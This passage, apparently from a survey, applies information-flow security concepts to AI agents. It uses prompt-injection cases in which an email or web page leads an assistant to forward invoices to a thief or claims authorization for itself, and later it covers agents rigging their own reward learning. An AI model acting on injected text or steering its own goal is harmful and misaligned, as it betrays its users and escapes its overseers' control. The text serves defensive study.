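Non-occlusion seems especially important for agents. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive definition that calls a program secure if, for any two runs, either both look the same to the observer or at least one declassifies something. This definition satisfies the other three principles but not non-occlusion. If endorsement replaced declassification in it, an assistant that endorsed the amount in email C and then obeyed the instruction below it would count as secure.

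When a definition fails one of the four principles, Sabelfeld and Sands treat the failure as a sign of a possible weakness, which the definition's supporters should be able to justify. They do not require every definition to satisfy all four.

### Who controls the exception

Definitions of what a program may release don't always prevent an attacker from controlling the release. Zdancewic and Myers addressed this in 2001 with robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a short program:

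```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret and `y` is public. An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy another secret into `z` controls what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

Let $R(s, a)$ be what the attacker sees when the secret is $s$ and the attack is $a$. In a simplified form, robust declassification requires that for all secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$ and all attacks $a$ and $a'$,

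$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \implies R(s_1, a') = R(s_2, a').$$

In a robust program, if an attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one attack, they can't do so with any other. An attacker who interferes with the program therefore learns no more than one who only watches. This makes the program easier to analyse, because its designers need only consider what it reveals when nobody attacks it. They still need to consider that, because a program that always publishes the password to everyone is also robust.

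The login page is not robust. If the password is either "melon" or "olive", guessing "lemon" fails in both cases and doesn't reveal which it is, but guessing "melon" does. For such programs, Myers and colleagues added an operation that endorses untrusted data, allowing it to influence a release. They called the resulting weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

### Endorsing what the sender could not read

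Endorsement creates a new danger, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) also demonstrates with a password checker. The checker labels the guess as both secret and untrusted, endorses it, compares it with the password and declassifies the result. Existing systems accepted this program. But faulty or malicious code could pass the password itself as the guess, because the rules allow one secret to flow into another. An attacker could then log in without knowing the password.

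The same mistake allows cheating in a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and neither should learn the other's bid before the auction ends.

1. Alice sends a bid of 100 euros, labelled so that nobody can read it unless both she and Bob agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses it, so that neither of them can change it alone, and broadcasts it, still sealed.
3. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can compute with it. He submits "Alice's bid plus one".
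4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and then opens both. Bob wins with 101 euros.

Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another related one, and Bob's trick is this kind of attack. Cecchetti and colleagues prevent it by requiring transparent endorsement, which means a program may endorse information only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Each bid then gets a label that lets only its bidder release it, so a bid computed from Alice's can't pass as Bob's own. The password checker similarly needs to give the guess a label that lets the guesser read it. The real password can't flow into a variable with that label.

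Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification, which means attackers must not influence which secrets a program releases, with transparent endorsement, which means secrets must not influence which of the attacker's data it endorses. Testing either condition requires comparing four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. The definition disregards inept attacks, such as supplying the same value twice when two different values would have revealed a secret choice. Cecchetti and colleagues designed a type system, a set of rules for checking a program before it runs, and proved that every program it accepts has the property. They also used the rules in a small web application with a password login.

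An invoice assistant could make the checker's mistake. Suppose a fourth email, D, gives a thief's account number and the line "Amount due: as stated in your order". The thief doesn't know the amount. If the assistant fills in 400 euros from the user's private order and then compares the invoice with the order, the amounts will match. The comparison is a useful check only if the sender had to supply the amount. Transparent endorsement would forbid the assistant to treat the completed invoice as the sender's own, because it contains information that the sender couldn't read.

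### The decision to trust

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest another restriction, robust endorsement, under which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse data. The type system of Cecchetti and colleagues includes a rule to this effect, since a program may endorse something only at a point that untrusted data did not cause it to reach. For an agent, the rule would separate these two lines:

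```
if user_asked_to_follow_page then steps := endorse(page_steps)
if page_claims_permission then steps := endorse(page_steps)
```

In both cases, the agent endorses text that a stranger wrote. The permission comes from the user in the first case but from the page in the second, so the stranger has in effect approved their own instructions. The office email that OpenAI described relied on agents making the second kind of decision, since it claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorization.

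Taken strictly, robust endorsement would forbid some sensible checks. If an agent endorses a message only after verifying its digital signature, its decision depends on the signature, which arrives as untrusted data. An attacker without the signing key can damage a genuine message so that it fails the check. Designers would probably accept this, because the attacker still can't get a forged message endorsed.

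A language model that reads a page and then judges whether to trust it cannot guarantee robust endorsement, because the words on the page may change its judgement in either direction. To satisfy robust endorsement, the model would have to use only trusted input to decide which sources it may follow and for what purpose.

### "Follow the instructions in this recipe"

Suppose a user gives an assistant a link to a recipe blog and writes "follow the instructions in this recipe". The assistant can control the oven, order groceries and send email. The recipe is untrusted text, but the user has asked the assistant to act on it. A rule against following any instructions on the page would prevent the assistant from doing what the user asked, but endorsing the whole page would let its author send email from the user's account.

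| Dimension | Question | A reasonable answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | What has the user delegated? | The choice of ingredients, quantities and cooking steps | Whether a cooking step is safe |
| Who | Who delegated it, and to whom? | The user, to the recipe's author | Which text on the page the author wrote |
| Where | At which step may the recipe matter? | When the assistant sets the oven or orders food | Which settings and purchases are acceptable |
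| When | For how long? | Until the meal is ready | Which version of the page counts, if it changes |

We could require the assistant to do the same thing with any two pages that contain the same cooking steps. A line telling it to email the user's contacts would then not change what it does. But the assistant has to tell cooking steps from other text, and "order the saffron from our shop for 90 euros" could be either. The rule also doesn't protect the user from a bad recipe, because an instruction to heat oil far beyond a safe temperature is a cooking step.

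**Who.** The user made the decision before the assistant opened the page, so the decision satisfies robust endorsement. This would not hold if the request had been "find a good recipe and follow it", because the assistant would have to choose among pages by reading them, and self-praise on a page could improve its chances of being chosen. Even with a single link, it isn't clear whose instructions the user meant, because the page may contain text from advertisers and from readers who recommend twice as much salt.

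Restricting the recipe's influence to certain steps keeps it away from the user's email, whatever the page contains. The recipe can still do harm within those steps, for instance by having the assistant order forty kilograms of flour. Limiting where the recipe has influence therefore works best with a limit on content, such as a maximum price.

**When.** The permission should presumably end with the meal. If the assistant stores "follow this site's instructions" in its memory, the site may still influence it next month. Somebody could also edit the page after the user looks at it but before the assistant cooks from it. Limiting the permission to the version the user saw would block such edits, but it would also block the author's corrections.

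The user's sentence answers almost none of these questions. An assistant could infer the missing answers from the user's purpose, which is presumably to have dinner. Sabelfeld and Sands left this "why" to the design stage because designers can settle it before anyone writes code. A general-purpose assistant gets a new purpose with each request, so it has to work out the terms of the exception while it is running. It could do so before opening the page, but then it would have to decide about the saffron without knowing that the page mentions any. If it waits until it has read the page, the page's author can influence how much the assistant believes the user has delegated.

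## 2003 to 2015: what integrity requires beyond independence, and how influence is measured

The definitions of noninterference and its exceptions restrict where influence may come from, but they do not require the result to be correct. This hardly matters for secrecy, because a program that garbles a secret has not revealed it. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, compare garbling to shredding a document, which only makes its secrets harder to recover. But an assistant cannot pay an invoice that has been garbled, so integrity requires more than independence from untrusted input.

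### Independence, invariance and correctness

Li and colleagues sorted a textbook's eight meanings of integrity, which range from "unmodified" to "meaningful and correct", into three requirements.

| Requirement | Definition | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (noninterference) | $f_T(t,u) = f_T(t,u')$ for all $t$, $u$ and $u'$ | No email can change the plan |
| Invariance | $\varphi(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(f(a))$ for all $a$ | If the plan was within budget before, it still is afterwards |
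| Correctness | $f(x) = \pi(x)$ for all $x$ | The plan is the one that the user's request calls for |

Here $f$ is the program, $f_T$ is its trusted output, $t$ is trusted input, and $u$ and $u'$ are untrusted inputs. The condition $\varphi$ holds for valid data. The specification $\pi$ gives the correct output for every input.

Independence from untrusted inputs does not guarantee a correct result. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should add two trusted numbers. If somebody replaces $a+b$ with $a-b$, or with $a-a$, which is always zero, the result still depends only on trusted inputs, so the function passes every check on information flow.

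For the same reason, such checks can stop untrusted code from leaking secrets but can't protect integrity from it. If the rules keep a secret away from the code's public outputs, the code can't leak it, however malicious its author. But the code can still return wrong results computed only from trusted data. Li and colleagues therefore suggest treating anything that untrusted code returns as untrusted. This would apply to an AI planner that never opens the inbox, if an attacker had tampered with its model's training.

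Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that a system can damage integrity without an attacker or any other contact with the outside world, just by computing something incorrectly. Strong integrity therefore requires a proof that the program is correct, which is often very hard to produce.

Birgisson and colleagues distinguished two forms of invariance in 2010. Value invariance means that an expression has the same value before and after the program runs. If the expression is the sum of two bank balances, a program may move money between the accounts but may not change the total. Predicate invariance means that if a condition is true before the program runs, it is true afterwards. If the condition is "this account is in credit", a program may not overdraw the account, but it may bring an overdrawn account into credit. Value invariance of the same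 condition would also forbid bringing the account into credit, because the condition would change from false to true.

Both are special cases of what Birgisson and colleagues call a generalized invariant. If the program turns memory $m$ into memory $m'$, this requires

$$P\big(m(e_1),\, m'(e_2)\big)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are expressions and $P$ is a relation between their values. Using the same expression twice with equality as $P$ gives value invariance, and using the same condition twice with "implies" gives predicate invariance. The general form can also express correctness, since it can relate the final result to the initial data in any way. It can't express independence, because it concerns one run at a time and independence concerns pairs of runs.

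### Five agents

An agent's goal can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose we write the goal down as a plan and compare the plan before and after the agent does some work.

| What the agent does | Independent of untrusted text? | Goal unchanged? | Goal correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims from the start to forward invoices to a thief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switches from order 114 to order 115 at the user's request | Yes | No | Yes |
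| Turns "400 euros" into "4,000 euros" when rewriting its own notes | Yes | No | No |
| Adds a second GitLab issue to its task after reading the first | No | No | Arguably |
| Starts forwarding invoices after reading email C | No | No | No |

The agent with a fixed bad goal passes two of the three tests. It would also pass a test of predicate invariance, such as "if the goal was acceptable, it still is", because its goal was never acceptable.

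The agent whose user switches orders should change its goal, and it does. Menon and colleagues' warning that an agent with a perfectly fixed goal may resist correction is therefore a reason not to require value invariance, but it doesn't count against noninterference, which lets the user change the goal at any time. This is perhaps the best argument for using noninterference as a specification of goal stability.

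Sometimes value invariance is the right requirement, for instance if a developer sets a spending limit of 500 euros that even the user may not raise. Noninterference can't express this rule if the user and the developer are both trusted, because an assistant that doubled the limit to 1,000 euros would be using only trusted data. Birgisson and colleagues make the same point about access control, where noninterference can't forbid a particular person to write to a particular file because it restricts only flows between levels.

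The third agent in the table made a copying error without any attacker's involvement, and its later payments will use the wrong figure. Even if an email was in the inbox at the time, changing that email would not change the error, so noninterference holds.

Value invariance implies independence, because if a trusted goal never changes in any run, then untrusted text never changes it either. Predicate invariance does not imply independence, because a stranger's email could replace one acceptable goal with another. Correctness implies independence only if the right answer doesn't depend on untrusted text. The GitLab agent's right answer may well depend on untrusted text, since a good summary might have to cover an issue the user had never heard of.

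### Checking the requirements while a program runs

Birgisson and colleagues also designed a monitor that runs alongside a program and enforces all of these requirements. To check a value invariant, it stores the value at the start, compares it with the value at the end, and doesn't let the program finish if they differ. This check raises no false alarms, but the monitor's check for independence does, as does Denning and Denning's analysis. For instance, the monitor stops a program that copies an email into the plan and then overwrites the copy with a safe plan.

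The same monitor can enforce **delimited endorsement**, the integrity counterpart of delimited release, by comparing an expression's value at endorsement with its initial value. An assistant permitted to endorse the amount on an invoice could not first overwrite that amount with another number from the email.

Li and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard for invariants. A wrapper runs the program, tests the result, and keeps the old data if the result fails. An assistant's program could use this to accept a revised plan only if it stays within budget. The method needs a test that a computer can carry out, so it could check the budget but not whether the plan is what the user would have wanted.

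### Contamination

Another way to relax noninterference is to allow untrusted input limited influence. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that combines readings from trusted and untrusted sensors. Combining them may be acceptable if the untrusted readings can't distort the result too much. To define "too much", they use quantitative information flow, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another.

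One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, the uncertainty about a variable $X$, called its entropy, is

$$H(X) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr(x)}.$$

Eight equally likely values give 3 bits. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If $U$ is the untrusted input, $T$ the trusted input and $O$ the trusted output, Clarkson and Schneider define **contamination** as

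$$C = I(U; O \mid T) = H(U \mid T) - H(U \mid T, O).$$

This measure is the mutual information between untrusted input and trusted output, given the trusted input. It is how much someone who knows the trusted input could learn about the untrusted input from the trusted output. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" gives a standard measure of leaked secrets.

Their simplest example uses XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The user's bit is 1 for "pay" and 0 for "hold", and a stranger's bit of 1 reverses the decision.

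| User's bit $t$ | Stranger's bit $u$ | Output $t$ xor $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (pay) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (hold) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (hold) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (pay) |

If all four rows are equally likely, someone who knows only the user's bit has 1 bit of uncertainty about the stranger's. Seeing the output removes all of that uncertainty, so contamination is 1 bit. For example, if the user chose "pay" and the output is "hold", the stranger's bit must be 1.

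Leaving out the trusted input would give the wrong answer. Payments and holds are equally common whether the stranger's bit is 0 or 1, so the mutual information between that bit and the output is zero. Leaving out the trusted input can also overstate the untrusted input's influence. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, imagine an untrusted input that is always an exact copy of the trusted one. If the program outputs the trusted input and ignores the copy, the output still matches the copy.

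This leads to another difference from secrecy. Chothia and colleagues' derivation gives

$$I(U; O \mid T) = I(U; T, O) - I(U; T).$$

For leaked secrets, the last term is zero because an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't choose public inputs that depend on it. So existing tools for measuring leaks can leave the term out. In the integrity version, however, an attacker may know the trusted input and tailor an attack to it. For example, the supplier who sends the invoice presumably knows what the user ordered.

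### Why two runs can give two bits and not three

Contamination doesn't simply add up over several runs. Clarkson and Schneider show this with a program that outputs the bitwise AND of two strings, which has a 1 only where both strings have a 1. An attacker chooses one string at random and keeps it for every run. The user supplies the other and can change it each time.

| Run | User's string | Attacker's string | Output | What the output reveals | Bits in this run alone |
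|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0110 | 0000 | The attacker's last bit is 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0110 | 0010 | The attacker's last two bits are 10 | 2 |

Adding the amounts measured for each run gives 3 bits, but the output has revealed only two of the attacker's bits, because run 2 repeats the bit that run 1 showed. To get the right total, Clarkson and Schneider update the probabilities after each run. After run 1, only strings that end in 0 remain possible, so run 2 adds only 1 more bit.

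An agent reads the same email at every step of its loop, so adding up the contamination from each step could greatly exaggerate the total. Even a small total can affect many actions, because a single bit that reverses the user's decision could do so for every invoice the assistant handles.

When each run has different inputs, their total influence depends on how they combine. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two ways of finding a secret number. The questions "is it 17?" and "is it at least 17?" each have two possible answers, so each reveals at most 1 bit. Ten questions of the first kind can distinguish only 11 cases, whereas ten well-chosen questions of the second kind can distinguish 1,024. Likewise, a stranger whose ten emails can each flip a different setting has 1,024 possible goals to choose from, but only two if all ten emails flip the same setting.

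### Suppression

A message can also lose integrity because part of it is missing, which Clarkson and Schneider call **suppression**. In the simplest case, the program should pass on its trusted input unchanged, and suppression is $H(T \mid O)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains after someone sees the output. They use three small programs to show that contamination and suppression are different. In the table below, $t$ is a trusted bit, $u$ an untrusted bit and $n$ random noise, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

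| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Output both $t$ and $u$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Output $t$ xor $n$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Output $t$ xor $u$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first program outputs the user's bit intact, next to a stranger's bit. This counts as contamination even though a careful reader could ignore the stranger's bit. The second program loses the user's bit with no stranger involved. In the third, the stranger's bit reaches the output and the user's bit can't be recovered.

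Chothia and colleagues illustrate the difference between contamination and suppression with Libor, an interest rate calculated by averaging the estimates of several London banks. Some banks tried to rig it by reporting false figures. Contamination measures how far a dishonest bank can control the result, and suppression measures how far it can hide the true rate. A bank that reports figures at random might hide the true rate without being able to move the result toward a value it chose.

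Both the attacker and the program can cause suppression, so Clarkson and Schneider measure their shares separately. The attacker's share is the difference between the most and the least suppression that any choice of untrusted inputs can produce. Suppose a program XORs a two-bit message with two bits from an attacker and adds one bit of its own noise. If the attacker sends random bits, both bits of the message are suppressed. If the attacker always sends 00, the noise still suppresses 1 bit. The attacker and the program are therefore each responsible for 1 bit.

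Repeating a message can reduce suppression. If each bit arrives correctly with probability 0.9, sending it three times and taking the majority raises the probability to 0.972. Running an agent three times and taking the majority decision may help less, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and runs that all read the same malicious email may well make the same mistake.

Most programs are meant to do more than pass on their input, so Clarkson and Schneider also define program suppression:

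$$PS = H(O_{\text{spec}} \mid O_{\text{impl}}).$$

Suppression is the uncertainty about the specification's output that remains after someone sees the program's output. One example is a program that should add ten numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it skips the first number, it suppresses exactly 1 bit. If it adds all ten and an eleventh number that an attacker chose at random, it suppresses about 0.93 bits. This is less than 1 bit because a few totals still reveal the correct sum, such as a total of 0, which is possible only if all eleven numbers are 0.

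Swapping the labels turns contamination into leakage, but swapping them in program suppression produces nothing useful. The result would measure how much a program's public output fails to reveal about the *correct* public output, which is unrelated to whether the program keeps its secrets. Clarkson and Schneider concluded that the traditional duality between secrecy and integrity was incomplete. *Quantification of integrity* (2014), the journal version of their paper, also reports no interesting counterpart for suppression.

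Secrecy and integrity can even conflict. When a program releases part of a secret, the bits it leaks and the bits it suppresses always add up to the information in the secret, so any gain in privacy is an equal loss of published information. For example, if someone's year of birth is already public, their full date of birth contains about 8.5 more bits. Publishing only the month leaks about 3.6 of those bits and suppresses the other 4.9.

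### An agent that always does the opposite

Program suppression is closer to correctness than noninterference is, but it measures whether the right answer can be recovered from the output, not whether the output is right. Clarkson and Schneider accept this limitation deliberately. A program that prints the correct bits in reverse order has zero suppression, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it.

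This is a serious gap for an agent that acts on the world. Suppose a user can tell an assistant to pay or to hold, and the assistant always does the opposite. An observer could work out the user's request perfectly from the assistant's action, so suppression is zero. Strangers have no influence on the action, so contamination is also zero.

The agent with a fixed bad goal can also score zero on both measures. If the specification always requires the same output, there is no uncertainty about the right answer, so there is nothing to suppress. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program that should always output 42 has zero program suppression, whatever it actually outputs. An assistant ordered never to forward invoices would also have zero program suppression, even if it forwarded every one.

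Chothia and colleagues noticed that the measure doesn't require the implementation to produce the specified result. They proposed another that measures how well a program's outputs match those of its specification, including specifications that involve chance. They also built a tool to calculate such measures, which handled programs with up to about four million possible states in a few hours on a desktop computer. An agent that reads arbitrary emails has far too many possible inputs for this approach.

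### One input in a million

Contamination is an average that depends on how likely each untrusted input is, so it can make a dangerous program look almost harmless. Suppose an email contains a 20-bit code, which can take $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ values. The assistant behaves correctly for all but one of these values, which makes it abandon the user's goal and forward invoices to a thief.

Suppose first that every code is equally likely, so the goal flips with probability $p = 2^{-20}$. Since the trusted input and the code together determine the goal, contamination equals the entropy of the goal:

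$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} \approx 0.0000191 + 0.0000014 \approx 0.00002 \text{ bits}.$$

An attacker who knows the code can still choose between the two goals. We can measure this influence by the **channel capacity**, which is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. Here an attacker reaches it by sending the special code half the time, which makes the two goals equally likely and gives 1 bit.

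For a deterministic program with the trusted input fixed, capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs that untrusted input can produce. *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) used this to measure an attacker's influence over real programs. Clarkson and Schneider suggested defining maximum contamination as the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate a user's information, but left the details to later research.

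Smith criticised mutual information for a similar reason in work on secrecy. Suppose an attacker gets one guess at a 64-bit secret. One program reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise outputs 1. Another always reveals the last nine bits.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals everything one time in eight | About 8.2 bits | About 1 in 8 | About 61 bits |
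| Always reveals nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in $2^{55}$ | 9 bits |

Mutual information ranks the second program as slightly worse, although the first is far more dangerous. Smith proposed measuring the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try. **Min-entropy leakage** is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output}}{\text{chance of guessing correctly before}}.$$

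For a deterministic program whose secrets are all equally likely, this measure is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is also the channel capacity. A password checker has two outputs, so it leaks 1 bit. The assistant with the special code has the same structure, so the measure again gives 1 bit. Before seeing the goal, an observer has one chance in 1,048,576 of guessing the code. Seeing the goal doubles that to two in 1,048,576, because the observer is certain to guess correctly if the goal has flipped.

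The same assistant can therefore get very different scores.

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Contamination if all codes are equally likely | 0.00002 |
| Contamination if the attacker always sends the special code | 0 |
| Contamination in a single run where the special code arrives, for an observer who thought all codes equally likely | 20 |
| Channel capacity | 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage if all codes are equally likely | 1 |

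The zero arises because everyone already knows what a fully predictable attacker will send, so nobody learns anything from the result. The 20 arises because an observer who sees the goal flip can deduce the entire code. Clarkson and Schneider's measure for single runs correctly describes what the observer learns, but it is misleading as a measure of the attacker's power, because the attacker could only choose between two goals.

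Capacity is the most useful figure if the attacker knows the code or can find it by experiment. An attacker who doesn't know the code and can send only one email has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and honest senders would include it by chance just as rarely. The average is therefore of some use, but it describes accidents better than attacks. Random testing has the same weakness, since a million tests with random codes would miss the special one about 39% of the time.

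### Models that choose at random

Capacity has to take account of chance if the agent's model does. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe min-capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all distributions of inputs. With the labels changed and the trusted input $t$ fixed, it is

$$\log_2 \sum_{g} \max_{u} \Pr(g \mid t, u).$$

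For each goal $g$, one finds the highest probability that any email $u$ gives it, then adds up these probabilities. If no email influences the goal, the sum is 1 and the capacity is zero, as noninterference requires.

Suppose an agent always keeps its goal when nobody attacks, and the best possible attack changes the goal with probability $s$. The highest probability of keeping the goal is 1 and the highest probability of changing it is $s$, so the min-capacity is $\log_2(1+s)$. An attack that works half the time, as OpenAI's office email did, would give about 0.58 bits, and one that works 2% of the time about 0.03 bits. Min-capacity is always at least as large as channel capacity, which is about 0.32 bits for the attack that works half the time. Calculating either capacity requires the best attack among all possible emails, not just the best that testers have tried.

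### Why bits don't rank harm

All of these measures count how many outcomes a stranger can tell apart or bring about, regardless of how bad they are. Suppose an email can determine whether one assistant pays matching invoices or sends all invoices to a thief, which is 1 bit of influence. In a second assistant, an email can affect only which of 1,024 equally harmless wordings appears in the final report to the user, which is 10 bits. A rule that allowed up to 5 bits would accept the dangerous assistant and reject the harmless one.

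Leaving the wording out of the protected output would fix this example, but the same problem arises with goals. Ten bits could determine only which of 1,024 matching invoices the assistant pays first, while one bit is enough to determine whether it steals.

Researchers on secrecy met a related problem and introduced gain functions to deal with it. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let an analyst specify how much an attacker benefits from each possible guess. An attacker might benefit from guessing part of a secret, or from coming close to it. If $\pi_x$ is the probability of secret $x$, and $g(w,x)$ is the gain from guess $w$ when the secret is $x$, the attacker's best expected gain is

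$$V_g = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x).$$

The leakage is the logarithm of this gain after the attacker sees the output divided by the gain before. If only an exact guess earns anything, this is min-entropy leakage. Min-capacity bounds the leakage from above for every gain function with values between 0 and 1, so a program with a tiny min-capacity can't multiply any such gain by much.

A gain can grow by a large factor and still be small, however, as Alvim and colleagues show with a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords. A program reveals one password, chosen at random, and says whose it is. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still practically zero. The chance of guessing the password of one user, whom the attacker may choose, rises from $2^{-10}$ to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, so the leakage is 10 bits in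 either case. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the gain before the program runs and the gain after, which can represent the money that an attacker expects to make.

Gain functions don't transfer directly to an agent's goal. After swapping secrecy for integrity, the measure would score how well an observer could guess what an email contained, but the attacker wrote the email and has no need to guess. The measure has to assign value to the agent's resulting goal instead, because the threat is what the attacker can make the agent do.

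One could define a measure of this kind by giving each goal $g$ a cost $h(g)$. For example, forwarding invoices to a thief might cost the user 10,000 euros. For a fixed user request, the influence of untrusted text would be the highest expected cost that any email can cause, minus the expected cost with an ordinary email.

| What an email can do | Capacity | Possible increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
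| Select one of 1,024 harmless wordings | 10 bits | 0 euros |
| Flip the goal with a special code | 1 bit | 10,000 euros |
| Flip the goal 2% of the time | About 0.03 bits (min-capacity) | 200 euros |

If we averaged over random codes instead of taking the worst one, the estimated cost of the special code would be about one cent. The worst case is the right measure against an attacker, for the same reason that capacity was.

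A low score on this measure would not establish noninterference, since a stranger could still change the goal in ways that have zero cost. The measure would also miss an agent whose goal was bad from the start, because its cost would be equally high with every email. Someone also has to set the costs in advance, including those for goals nobody has thought of yet.

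## 2020 to 2022: conditions on goal change in alignment theory

While the security researchers worried about strangers corrupting a system's results, some alignment theorists worried that an agent might corrupt its own goal. An agent that is still learning what people want may find some of their possible answers easier to satisfy than others, which gives it a reason to steer people toward those answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined two conditions that would prevent this. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, started from living things and asked what separates the inside of an organism from its surroundings. Neither text mentions noninterference, so the comparisons with it here are this report's own.

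### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for $n$ steps. The complete record is a history, $h_n$, and a reward function $R$ gives each complete history a score. A **reward-learning process** $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function once the history is complete:

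$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers both an agent that asks its programmers what they want and one that writes down a goal for itself and then reads it back.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it gives each possible environment $\mu$ a probability and updates these as observations arrive. The learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

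$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n).$$

The agent can then affect how much it learns about the facts that determine its goal, but it can't change those facts. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the paper, gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on a tossed coin. The agent can choose whether to look at the coin. If it can also turn the coin over, it can choose its own goal, so the process is no longer uninfluenceable.

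A weaker condition concerns only averages. Let $e(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h_n$. The process is **unriggable** if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where a policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

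### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points, while one who wants to be a doctor gets 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

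| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

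In the first case, both parents would reveal the same fact. In the last, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

In the middle case, neither parent is more likely to recommend banking, so the child can't change the average recommendation by choosing which parent to ask. The process is still influenceable, because no rule $\eta$ can handle the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the child becomes certain that banking is right, so $\eta$ must select banking in every world that is still possible, including this one. If the child asks the father, the same reasoning requires $\eta$ to select medicine in this world instead.

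The choice of parent, like the stranger's bit in the XOR program, makes no difference on average but can determine the career once we fix what each parent would say. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), guessed that uninfluenceability is like having no effect in any individual case, and unriggability is like having no effect on average. Noninterference compares runs with the same trusted inputs, so it is closer to uninfluenceability than to unriggability.

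An agent's influence over its own goal can do damage even when it leaves the probability of each goal unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white if a coin lands heads and as black if it lands tails, and that will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. The process is unriggable, because the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win whether or not it swaps. But it will swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

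Armstrong later pointed out, in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), that this kind of unriggability is also fragile. If the child in the middle case finds the mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker", asking her will certainly lead to banking, while asking the father will still lead to it only half the time. The child can then rig the process by choosing whom to ask. In an uninfluenceable process, such a discovery would change the child's expectations equally whichever parent the child then asked.

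Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, if environments can be added to the set the agent considers possible. For the middle case, Armstrong suggests a ghost that takes over whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child hears the same answers with the same probabilities, but they now depend only on what the ghost thinks.

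Since the averages match, the best policy is also the same, so the chess player has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also loses on purpose. The counterpart believes that the coin will land one way if it swaps and the other way if it doesn't. Its goal is a fixed fact in every world it considers possible, but those worlds are absurd. Uninfluenceability therefore protects a goal only as well as the agent's beliefs describe the real environment.

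### What rigging leads to

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under either reward function.

| The child asks | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Score under that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | **9** |
| The father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | **1** |

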